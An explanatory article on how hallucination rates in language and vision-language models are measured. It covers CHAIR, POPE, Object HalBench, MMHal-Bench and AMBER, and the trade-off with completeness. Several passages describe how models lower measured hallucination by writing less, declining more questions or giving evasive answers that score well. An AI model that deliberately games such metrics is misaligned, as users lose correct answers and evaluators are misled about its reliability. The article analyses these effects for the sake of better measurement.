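# How researchers measure hallucination rates and the trade-off with completeness in generated text

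## What hallucination rates count

A hallucination is content in an AI model's output that contradicts or is not supported by the image, the source document or established facts. The term applies both to language models, which power chatbots, and to vision-language models, which take images as well as text and produce text. For example, a summary might give a company a profit that the article never mentioned, a caption might put a dog in a photograph of an empty street, or a chatbot might make up a birthday for an obscure person.

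Researchers compare models by how often the models hallucinate and publish the result as a hallucination rate. Two teams can report very different rates for the same outputs because they count different things. A model can also lower any of these rates by writing less, so some researchers also measure completeness, which is how much of what a good response should contain appears in the output.

### Untrue to the source, untrue to the world

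*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source sentence. Researchers working on summarization applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to include factual errors.

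The older and newer senses of hallucination can conflict. Researchers call agreement with the given source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines one type of hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the source, regardless of the facts, and another as a false claim, regardless of the source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a prompt dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model writes 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the prompt. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model which replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count that reply as a hallucination, while one who tests general knowledge might not.

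Liu and colleagues propose that whoever builds an evaluation should state what it takes as the truth, how much of that truth the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A response then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. They label a claim "unknown" if the reference neither confirms nor refutes it, and would not automatically treat it as a hallucination. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and counts as an error any claim that neither Wikipedia nor a Google search supports. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses the model's own training data as the reference, so a model that repeats a popular falsehood from that data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

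Published work is often vague about what it counts as a hallucination. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) examined 64 evaluations from 2019 to 2024 in which people looked for hallucinations in generated text. Most checked the output against the input, and only seven papers used outside knowledge. Eleven did not make clear what the annotators checked against, and five did not define hallucination.

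### Unit, test and denominator

Hallucination rates differ in the unit they count. A response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this level when it treats any response with one or more falsehoods as an error. For image captions, researchers often use an object-level rate, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. For longer text, they usually use a claim-level rate, the share of checked claims that are wrong or unsupported, where a claim is the smallest statement that a checker can verify by itself. For short factual questions, the unit is the question, and each answer is right, wrong or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

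Each unit then needs a test of correctness, and the choice of test affects the measured rate considerably. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared published methods for making language models more accurate. When the checker verified biographies against the subject's own Wikipedia article instead of the evidence used in the main test, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the methods that produce long responses, and their ranking changed. Some of that drop may not reflect model errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that a true statement about who directed a film may be missing from the page of an actor who appeared in it.

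A hallucination rate also depends on whether the denominator is all the questions asked or only those the model answered. Bang and colleagues put short questions drawn from Wikipedia to thirteen models, all from 2024 or earlier. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 83% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4%. Of the questions they answered, Llama got 48% wrong and GPT-4o got 45% wrong. Of all the questions asked, Llama gave wrong answers to about 8% and right answers to only 9%, while GPT-4o gave wrong answers to about 43% and right answers to 53%. A user can use the rate for answered questions to judge how far to trust an answer, and the rate for all questions to estimate how often to expect a false one. *HALoGEN* (2025), another benchmark, calculates its claim-level rate over answered prompts only and reports the share of prompts answered alongside it.

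### Precision, recall and F1

In a hypothetical example, three models caption a photograph of a kitchen that contains six objects: a cat, a table, a kettle, a bowl, a chair and a window. That list is the reference.

| Caption | Objects named | Of these, in the photograph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A cat on a table." | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "A cat sits on a table beside a kettle and a vase." | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
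| "A cat sits on a table with a kettle, a bowl, a vase and a clock, near a chair and a window." | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Precision is the share of what the caption mentions that is correct, so it equals one minus the object-level rate (or, for text, one minus the claim-level rate). Recall is the share of the reference that the caption mentions, and it is the number that stands for completeness. Several image benchmarks call it coverage. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

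F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low when either one is low. The caption "A cat" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.17. Its F1 is 0.29, whereas the ordinary average of 0.58 overstates its quality.

The middle and last captions have the same object-level rate, 25%, although the last one covers the whole kitchen. At the response level, both fail and only the two-object caption passes. The overall object-level rate for the set depends on how the captions are combined. Pooling all the mentioned objects gives 3 wrong out of 14, or 21%, while averaging the three captions' separate rates gives 17%. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) gives the pooled formula for captions, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over responses for long text.

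Recall is easy to measure here only because the photograph comes with a complete list. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that for an open question there is usually no exhaustive set of claims that an ideal answer would make. A common workaround is to set a number of correct claims that counts as enough. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects to checklists more generally. Two answers to a question about traditional dishes with a certain ingredient can name entirely different dishes and be equally good, and a history that gets every milestone right but puts them in the wrong order is still wrong. The same paper notes that most research on long answers has measured precision and comparatively little has measured recall.

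### How length links the units

A response-level hallucination rate, the share of responses with at least one error, is hard to interpret without knowing how long the responses are, and it penalizes models that write more. Suppose a model gets each claim wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a response of n claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five claims, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. To match the 23% of a model that makes five claims, a model that makes twenty would have to get only about 1.3% of them wrong.

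Real errors are not independent, so in principle the claim-level error rate barely constrains the response-level rate, which is the share of responses with at least one error. For example, if each response contains twenty claims and 5% of all claims are wrong, the response-level rate is 5% when one response in twenty is entirely false and the rest are correct, but 100% when every response has exactly one error.

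The best-known example of errors clustering comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a 2023 study of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered incorrectly that 9677 is not prime and justified this with a false factorisation, 13 × 745, although it answered correctly on a separate question that 13 is not a factor. Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in biographies written by GPT-4o and found little of it. The correlation between the correctness of one claim and the next was about 0.1, and it disappeared for claims further apart. When they planted a false first sentence, the accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a point.

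Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, interprets the evidence in the opposite way. In small open models of the Qwen3 family, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio grew with model size. Some of this could come from the subject, since a model that knows little about a person will make repeated errors about them. Chakrabarti compares only responses that contain both right and wrong claims, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The paper also reports that using a stronger model to guide word choice just after an error prevented 21–60% of the errors that would have followed directly.

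The two sets of numbers differ less than the two conclusions do. At an error rate of about 9%, roughly that of GPT-4o's longer biographies, a correlation of only 0.1 makes an error about twice as likely after another error as after a correct claim. The same correlation barely changes the response-level rate, lowering the 64% for twenty claims to 60%. A much larger departure from the formula would have to come from differences between prompts, with some responses full of errors and others free of them.

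Both studies find that the claim-level rate also rises with length. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. They attribute most of the decline to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably, because accuracy dropped more when the model stayed on one topic than when it moved between several. Chakrabarti estimates that the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biographies starts near 10% and almost triples by the end of the response, with a wide margin of error. A model can therefore lower its claim-level rate as well by stopping early.

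### Know more, say less, decline to answer

An empty response has no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a model that answers everything with "I don't know". The precision of such a response is zero divided by zero, so researchers have to choose how to count it, and their choice can decide the result. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a method called FAITH has a precision of 0.101 on one set of prompts if responses without any checkable claim score zero, and 0.781 if they are left out of the average. The gap implies that about seven in eight of its responses contained nothing to check.

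A model can thus lower its hallucination rate by knowing more, saying less, or declining to answer. A lower rate in the benchmarks and training experiments that follow could reflect any of the three. Knowing more has no downside for the user. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that most of the progress on short factual questions has come from models knowing more, and much less from models getting better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't.

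Methods that reduce hallucination in image descriptions often make the model say less. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that most of the existing methods in its comparison raised precision but noticeably lowered recall. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), a method that reduced invented objects also cut captions from 61.1 words to 29.6 and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. Part of the improvement remained when the model had the same length limit with and without the method, though it still wrote less with the method. Whether a hallucination rate reveals this effect can depend on whether it counts responses or objects. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a rival method lowered the response-level rate from 53% to 36%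 and shortened captions by 18%, but did not improve the object-level rate.

A model can name fewer kinds of object even when its captions stay about the same length. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examined four models tuned on preferences between responses. Their captions ran to 75–93 words, compared with 90 for the original model, but named 2.1 to 2.8 kinds of object instead of 3.2. All four hallucinated less, but none improved its F1 significantly.

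A model can make far fewer errors by declining more questions, even if it answers no more of them correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%.

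A model that declines to answer when unsure also withholds some answers that would have been right. Kalai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Judging by their scores, wrong answers fell from 28% of the questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a typical ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and found that cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. They would like researchers to show that a method gives users more correct answers than the original model at the same error rate, rather than report only a lower error rate.

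## The CHAIR metric for invented objects in captions

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, measures how often image captions mention objects that are not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as two rates, one at the response level and one at the object level. A program picks out the object names in a caption and compares them with a list of what the photograph contains, so CHAIR doesn't need a second AI model as a judge. The photographs come from MSCOCO (usually shortened to COCO), a collection in which people have outlined and labeled objects and written captions.

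### From words to objects

The program first splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars. It then looks up each word in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 object classes, so that "player" becomes "person". It ignores words that match no class. It handles two-word compounds separately, because otherwise "hot dog" would add a dog to the caption's list of objects.

The reference list for each photograph combines the labels on the outlined objects with the objects named in the human captions, which the program extracts by the same matching. An object counts as hallucinated only if it is not on this list.

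Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only COCO's object labels or only its human-written captions gave higher hallucination rates than using both, and they considered those higher rates incorrect in practice. COCO's annotators labeled dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, while people writing captions call all of them "table". With labels alone, a model that correctly mentions a coffee table would be counted as inventing a dining table. People also leave many objects out of their captions, so with captions alone, a correct mention of a chair in the background could count as an error.

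The two rates are:

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

The "s" in CHAIRs stands for sentence, because captions in 2018 were one sentence long, and the "i" in CHAIRi stands for instance. Researchers still call CHAIRs "sentence-level", even though they now count a whole description of several sentences as one unit.

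In the 2018 paper's opening example, a model captions a photograph of a woman on the phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption names three objects (person, cell phone and bench), but the photograph has no bench, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 0.33. CHAIRs is 1.00 because the caption contains an invented object. A second model says only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scores zero on both. The caption with the bench still scores higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, at 0.87 to 0.54.

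### What the 2018 tests found

Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions for COCO's usual test images contained an invented object, and 5.4% to 12.9% of the objects mentioned were invented. The model with the best result built its sentences around the output of an object detector.

Many captioning models of the time had a second round of training that used reinforcement learning to raise their CIDEr score directly. In the TopDown model, this raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised CHAIRs from 8.4% to 13.6% and CHAIRi from 6.1% to 8.8%. Of the five models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested with and without this training, three had a higher CHAIRs afterwards, one stayed at 17.7%, and one improved from 15.4% to 14.4%. They suspect that CIDEr does not penalize invented objects enough. In a model trained to make its captions hard to distinguish from human ones, both scores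 fell, CHAIRs from 10.7% to 8.2% and CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3.

The invented objects were usually plausible. The most common one for almost every model was a dining table, which often followed the words "sitting" or "top". Models that hallucinated more tended to make the same mistakes as a model that predicts words from the preceding text alone. Invented objects also appeared late, on average as the sixth word of a nine-word caption.

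To check whether CHAIR reflects what people want from a caption, Rohrbach and colleagues had crowdworkers rate captions from five models for 500 images. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, and combining it with a score for the absence of hallucination raised the correlation to 0.32. The gain was small, and most of the variation in people's preferences remained unexplained.

Some of that variation may come from differences between readers. The 2018 paper cites a study by Haley MacLeod and colleagues of how blind people experience computer-generated captions of social media images. They found that visually impaired people differ in whether they prefer coverage or correctness. Someone who cannot check the picture and cares most about correctness has good reason to want a low CHAIR score. Someone who prefers coverage might be better served by a caption with five real objects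 and one invented one than by a flawless caption with two objects, but both CHAIR rates favor the shorter caption. Rohrbach and colleagues argued that captions are summaries and need not list everything, but they also called for research on measures that account for important missed objects.

### The protocol today

Vision-language models write paragraphs, whereas the 2018 models wrote nine-word captions, so researchers have adapted the test. In *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) follow what is now the usual procedure. They give the model 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and cap the output at 512 tokens (words or word fragments). The 80 classes, the synonym list and the combined reference are still those of 2018. *See Only When Needed* (2026) uses the same prompt and number of images, while *Mitigating Entangled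 Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* uses 1,000 images.

Most of these papers test ways to reduce hallucination in fairly old open models, so we can learn little from their scores about the best current systems. The table shows CHAIRs and CHAIRi, in percent, for unmodified models in three 2026 papers: the one by Jeong and colleagues, *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues), and *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues).

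| Model | Jeong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.6 / 15.6 | 52.2 / 14.5 | 48.3 / 14.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.6 / 14.0 | 56.2 / 24.8 | 50.9 / 13.2 |
| Shikra | – | 49.6 / 14.0 | 46.8 / 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.6 / 9.6 | 36.2 / 9.6 | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT | – | 27.0 / 7.6 | 40.7 / 12.1 |

Chance could account for the differences in the LLaVA-1.5 row. With 500 images and a true rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error for CHAIRs is about 4.4 percentage points, and doubling the sample to 1,000 images narrows it to about 3.1. The gap of almost 14 points for LLaVA-NeXT is too large to be explained by chance, though it may be partly because Hu and colleagues used a version with 7 billion parameters and Xiao and colleagues used one with 8 billion. The CHAIRi of 24.8% for InstructBLIP is also hard to reconcile with the other two papers. A new method's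 score is therefore much more informative when compared with a baseline that the same researchers ran on the same images than with a number copied from another paper.

Repeated runs can also give misleading error bars. *HALC* (2024) ran the test five times with different random seeds and reported a CHAIRs of 20.80 ± 0.08 for LLaVA-1.5 and 30.87 ± 5.45 for another open model, MiniGPT-4. Drawing a new sample of 500 images for each run should produce a spread of about two points for either model, so the reported spreads probably reflect something other than the choice of images.

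The token cap matters more than the sample. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 scores 24.8% on CHAIRs and 8.9% on CHAIRi with the same prompt and 500 COCO images but a cap of 64 tokens. With a cap of 512 tokens, Jeong and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found a CHAIRs more than twice as high and a CHAIRi 1.6 to 1.8 times as high. Judging by the word and token counts that Hu and colleagues give for other descriptions, 64 tokens is about 50 words, which cuts many detailed descriptions off partway. Shorter texts alone would lower CHAIRs, as they would any response-level rate, but not CHAIRi. The drop in CHAIRi is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that hallucinations become more frequent as a description goes on, much as the invented objects in the 2018 captions came late in the sentence.

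The two rates can move in opposite directions. Jeong and colleagues developed a method that makes a word less likely when the model's internal image data give it unusually weak support. With a limit on the size of this correction, LLaVA-1.5 scored 44.8% on CHAIRs and 12.7% on CHAIRi. Without the limit, CHAIRs fell to 39.2% but CHAIRi rose to 29.7%, because the model began to repeat itself. If a caption mentions an invented object ten times, CHAIRi counts ten errors, while CHAIRs counts the caption once.

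### Objections to the matching

CHAIR misses any invented object outside its 80 classes. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that it does not affect comparisons between methods, because the same metric scores them all. That is true only if the methods change errors inside and outside these classes by similar amounts. A method tuned on COCO objects could reduce the errors CHAIR counts and leave the rest unchanged.

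Matching words without regard to context causes other mistakes. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It can also count "cat" as one when the caption mentions a cat only as part of the text printed on a shirt. The paper excludes the word "orange" from its analyses because of the problems it caused, though including it did not change the conclusions. CHAIR also does not check the number of objects, so it finds no error if a caption describes two people and the photograph shows one.

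Missing labels push the rate up. If a model correctly reports a cup on a distant shelf that nobody labeled or mentioned, CHAIR counts the cup as an error. This probably happens more often in long descriptions, which include background details that short human captions skip. The closed vocabulary lowers the rate by hiding some real errors, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

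*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) also points out that many vision-language models were trained on COCO images and captions, so a test on COCO may underestimate how much they hallucinate elsewhere. The paper proposes a variant called CHAIR-MEN that replaces the synonym list with a comparison of meanings. A language-processing model turns each noun phrase and each class name into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The program first tries to match each phrase to an object in the image. If that fails, it tries to match the phrase to an object that is not in the image.

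This makes it practical to use Objects365, a collection with 365 classes, without writing synonyms and special rules for each one. The original list needs a rule for phrases such as "baby elephant" so that "baby" does not count as a person. For models that wrote captions of about ten words, the object-level rate rose from 3–5% on COCO to 12–17% on Objects365, while coverage, or recall, fell from 53–58% to 26–29%. Unfamiliar images may explain part of the higher rate, but the longer list of classes also lets the metric catch errors that it would have ignored before.

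The same paper does not use CHAIRs because it is sensitive to caption length. The paper's low object-level rates on COCO also suggest how much the wording of the prompt matters. A model that writes one short sentence names only one or two objects, usually the obvious ones, while a model given the standard prompt, which asks for detail, guesses more. Newer benchmarks such as AMBER and Object HalBench change the vocabulary or how objects are found, but they also score free descriptions.

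### Asking about objects directly

In 2023 Yifan Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces captions with yes-or-no questions. The model answers questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" about objects that are present and objects that are not. The absent objects are picked at random (the random setting), from the most common objects in the dataset (popular), or from objects that often occur alongside those in the picture (adversarial). The adversarial setting is usually the hardest. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answered 89.6% of the questions correctly in the random setting, 83.4% in the popular and 80.1% in the adversarial.

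POPE removes the effect of caption length and most problems with synonyms. It also helps separate the effect of unfamiliar images from that of unfamiliar objects. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, one model's adversarial accuracy fell from 81.4% on COCO to 70.8% on Objects365 images with questions about the same 80 classes, and to 64.1% with questions about the other 285. The new images accounted for more of the drop than the new classes.

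A model that correctly says an image contains no dog may still mention one when describing the image. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* calls question answering an untested proxy for hallucination in free text. The two kinds of test can rank models very differently. In *Beyond Single Models*, MiniGPT-4 had the lowest POPE accuracy of four models in every setting, with 58% in the adversarial setting against about 76% for each of the others. Yet it also had the lowest, and therefore best, CHAIRs score of the four, at 19.8%. It may have named fewer objects, which neither score measures.

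POPE also works only if the researcher can question the model. Some methods correct a finished caption, which leaves no model to question about the corrected text. *HALC* therefore proposed OPOPE, which keeps POPE's lists of present and absent objects but checks whether the caption mentions each one, counting a mention as a yes and no mention as a no.

When a caption leaves out a real chair, OPOPE counts the omission as a wrong "no", even though the caption doesn't say the chair is absent. Ordinary captions leave out many objects, so their recall is low. *HALC* therefore gives recall very little weight.

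### How much recall should count

The general formula for weighting precision and recall is F-beta, where P is precision and R is recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1. OPOPE uses β = 0.2, so β² is 0.04 and precision gets 25 times the weight of recall in the weighted harmonic mean (about 96% against 4%). Suppose a model has a precision of 90% and its recall falls from 80% to 40%. F1 drops from 85% to 55%, but F0.2 drops only from 90% to 86%. F0.2 would drop by about the same amount if precision fell from 90% to 86% and recall stayed at 80%.

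Hu and colleagues justify the low weight by noting that a faithful caption need not mention every object. That is reasonable for a single caption, but the low weight also means that F0.2 does little to penalize models that improve by saying less. In one of *HALC*'s tests, MiniGPT-4 had a precision of 91.2% and an F0.2 of 86.6%, which imply that its captions mentioned only about 38% of the listed objects that were present. Its F1 would have been about 54%.

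Hu and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-VL's F0.2 from 93.2% to 93.6%, but accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.4%. Working backwards from the formula gives a drop in recall from about 67% to 59%, which F0.2 alone would not show.

Other researchers keep CHAIR and report recall or F1 beside it. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) does so and also flags potentially unreliable CHAIR scores. Jeong and colleagues calculate precision as one minus CHAIRi and recall as the share of reference object classes that the captions mention, pooled over all images. Their F1 mixes units, because repeated mentions count in precision but not in recall, and it covers only the 80 COCO classes. It is still far more sensitive to omissions than F0.2. In their tests, a rival method, PAI, cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 52.6% to 42.4%, but F1 fell from 80.7% to 75.6%, which implies that recall dropped from about 77% to 67%.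 Their own method cut CHAIRs less, to 44.8%, with F1 almost unchanged at 80.9% and recall at about 75%.

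## Object HalBench and rates in long image descriptions

Object HalBench measures how often vision-language models invent objects when they describe an image in detail. It keeps CHAIR's two rates and COCO photographs, but uses a language model instead of a program with a synonym list to find the objects in each description. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that later papers follow. It also reports results from people who checked responses from the same models for errors of every kind, and these differ from the Object HalBench results in ways that affect how to interpret an object-level rate.

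### Eight prompts and two rates

The test uses 300 random images from COCO's validation set and eight prompts that ask for a detailed description. Yu and colleagues took four of the prompts from earlier research and had GPT-4 write the other four, so that scores would depend less on the wording of any one prompt. Four of the eight prompts mention colors, objects and people, and three are general requests for a description. The remaining one asks for the story the image seems to convey, which probably gives a model more room to guess.

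ChatGPT then reads each description and lists the objects described as visible. The researchers tell it to assume that the description is correct, so the list includes invented objects as well as real ones. They compare this list with COCO's labels for the photograph. Using ChatGPT should avoid many of the mistakes that CHAIR makes by ignoring context, but a real object can still count as invented if COCO's labels omit it.

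The object-level rate has the same formula as CHAIRi. The response-level rate differs from CHAIRs in its denominator:

Response-level rate = responses with an invented object / responses that name at least one COCO object

The main text of *RLHF-V* describes the response-level rate as the percentage of responses that have hallucinations. Only the appendix explains that the denominator leaves out responses that name no COCO object. Suppose a model describes 300 images. Sixty of the descriptions mention only light, mood and color, so they are left out. Of the remaining 240, 60 contain an invented object, which makes the response-level rate 60/240, or 25%. With all 300 responses in the denominator, as in CHAIRs, it would be 20%.

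The narrower denominator makes it harder for a model to improve its score by being vague. If this model had named objects in all 300 descriptions and made errors equally often, 75 would have contained an invented object, and the rate would still have been 25%. Under the broader denominator, the 60 vague descriptions would make hallucination appear a fifth less common. A model can still lower its Object HalBench rate by naming only one or two obvious objects.

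### RLHF-V and GPT-4V

RLHF-V is the name of both a training method and the resulting model. People corrected the hallucinated passages in about 1,400 responses, and Yu and colleagues trained an open model, Muffin, to prefer the corrected versions. On Object HalBench, this cut the response-level hallucination rate from 50.5% to 12.2% and the object-level rate from 24.5% to 7.5%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, had about the same rates.

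Human annotators marked the errors in 146 responses from each model, 50 to prompts from Object HalBench and 96 to prompts from MMHal-Bench, a set of questions about images. GPT-4 rated how informative the answers to the MMHal-Bench questions were.

| Measure | RLHF-V | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Object HalBench, object-level rate | 7.5% | 7.3% |
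| Human check: responses with an object error | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Human check: responses with a position error | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Human check: responses with a number error | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Human check: responses with any error | 55.5% | 45.9% |
| Informativeness score | 40.0 | 47.6 |

The object rates missed mistakes about things that are in the picture, such as a wrong position, number or action. These mistakes are common. Of the passages that people corrected for RLHF-V's training data, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes. In the human check, at most 43.8% of RLHF-V's responses had an object, position or number error (fewer if some had more than one of these types), and at least 11.7% had only errors of other kinds.

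The gap between 55.5% and 45.9% is 14 responses out of 146. If we treat the two sets of responses as independent samples, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 11 percentage points, so chance could account for it. Chance is much less likely to explain the large difference between each model's object errors and its total errors.

Object rates also don't measure how much a model describes. GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V. If the same ratio holds for COCO objects, GPT-4V's similar object-level rate means it named about twice as many correct objects and twice as many invented ones. Its response-level rate could stay close to RLHF-V's because its errors were more clustered. In the human check, 46% of GPT-4V's flawed responses contained 75% of its errors, while the same share of RLHF-V's errors was spread across 65% of its flawed responses.

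RLHF-V was less likely than GPT-4V to invent objects that are typical of a scene. Yu and colleagues measured how often each model invented the ten most common living room objects. GPT-4V's rate rose from 8.2% over the whole benchmark to 19.4% in living rooms, while RLHF-V's rose only from 5.5% to 8.0%. Averaged over living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, the increase was 5.0 percentage points for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V.

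### MMHal-Bench's combined score

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench to test a wider range of errors. Its 96 questions about images cover eight categories, including counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. The researchers chose questions that made one version of the open model LLaVA hallucinate, so hallucination rates on the benchmark are likely to be higher than in ordinary use.

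GPT-4 grades each response on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Informativeness | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Very informative, with good analysis | 6 | – |
| Very informative | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat informative | 4 | 1 |
| Not informative | 3 | 0 |

A response that scores 2 or less counts as hallucinated. Any hallucination puts even a very informative response below an uninformative one that is free of errors. The average score therefore combines hallucination and informativeness, so two models with the same average can have different hallucination rates. A model that scores 6 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest averages 3, as does a model that scores 3 on all of them, but their response-level rates are 50% and 0%.

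In the paper's own results, reinforcement learning raised the smaller LLaVA model's average score from 1.76 to 2.05, but its hallucination rate went from 67% to 68%. The larger model's score rose from 2.43 to 2.53, and its hallucination rate rose from 55% to 57%. These increases in the rate are only one or two questions out of 96, so the models hallucinated about as often as before, and the higher scores came from more informative responses.

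Evasive answers can also score well on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend pairing the benchmark with a test of general helpfulness. Under their scoring instructions, a model that answered every question with a harmless but uninformative remark should average 3, above the best score in their comparison, 2.53.

The grader, GPT-4, could not see the images because its public interface accepted only text at the time, so Sun and colleagues gave it the names of some objects in each image and a human-written answer. They report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether responses from two models contained a hallucination. Because both models hallucinated often, a grader that reported a hallucination every time would have been right roughly 70% of the time.

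Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not detect hallucinations reliably because the text annotations were incomplete. For example, if a response mentions a rope at the edge of the picture and the annotations do not, a grader without the image cannot check it. They kept GPT-4's informativeness ratings but had people judge hallucination. These judges found hallucinations in 52.1% of RLHF-V's responses and 31.3% of GPT-4V's.

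Automatic grading has since produced similar overall rates. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) lists 51.0% for RLHF-V and 28.1% for GPT-4V. This is some evidence in favor of the automatic grader, but overall rates can match even when the grader and human raters mark different responses as wrong.

### Coverage in AMBER

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that reports coverage separately from hallucination rates. Its 1,004 images come from test sets and free image collections, to avoid pictures that models saw in training. Annotators listed every visible object, including backgrounds such as floors, and absent objects that a model seemed likely to imagine.

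The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its description and keeps those that appear in AMBER's overall list of objects. Four measures follow:

CHAIR = mentioned objects that are not in the image / all mentioned objects

Cover = mentioned objects that are in the image / all annotated objects in the image

Hal = responses with at least one invented object / all responses

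Cog = mentioned objects that annotators expected models to imagine / all mentioned objects

AMBER's CHAIR is an object-level rate, but it is not directly comparable with Object HalBench's. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), AMBER calculates each score per response and then averages the results, whereas Object HalBench pools the objects from all responses.

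The 2023 results for six of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested are as follows, in percent:

| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 23.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 50.1 | 76.1 |

GPT-4V had a lower object-level hallucination rate than Qwen-VL but a higher response-level rate. It mentioned about a third more of the objects in each picture, which gave it more chances to make at least one mistake. MiniGPT-4 also mentioned more of the objects than Qwen-VL did, but its object-level rate was two and a half times Qwen-VL's.

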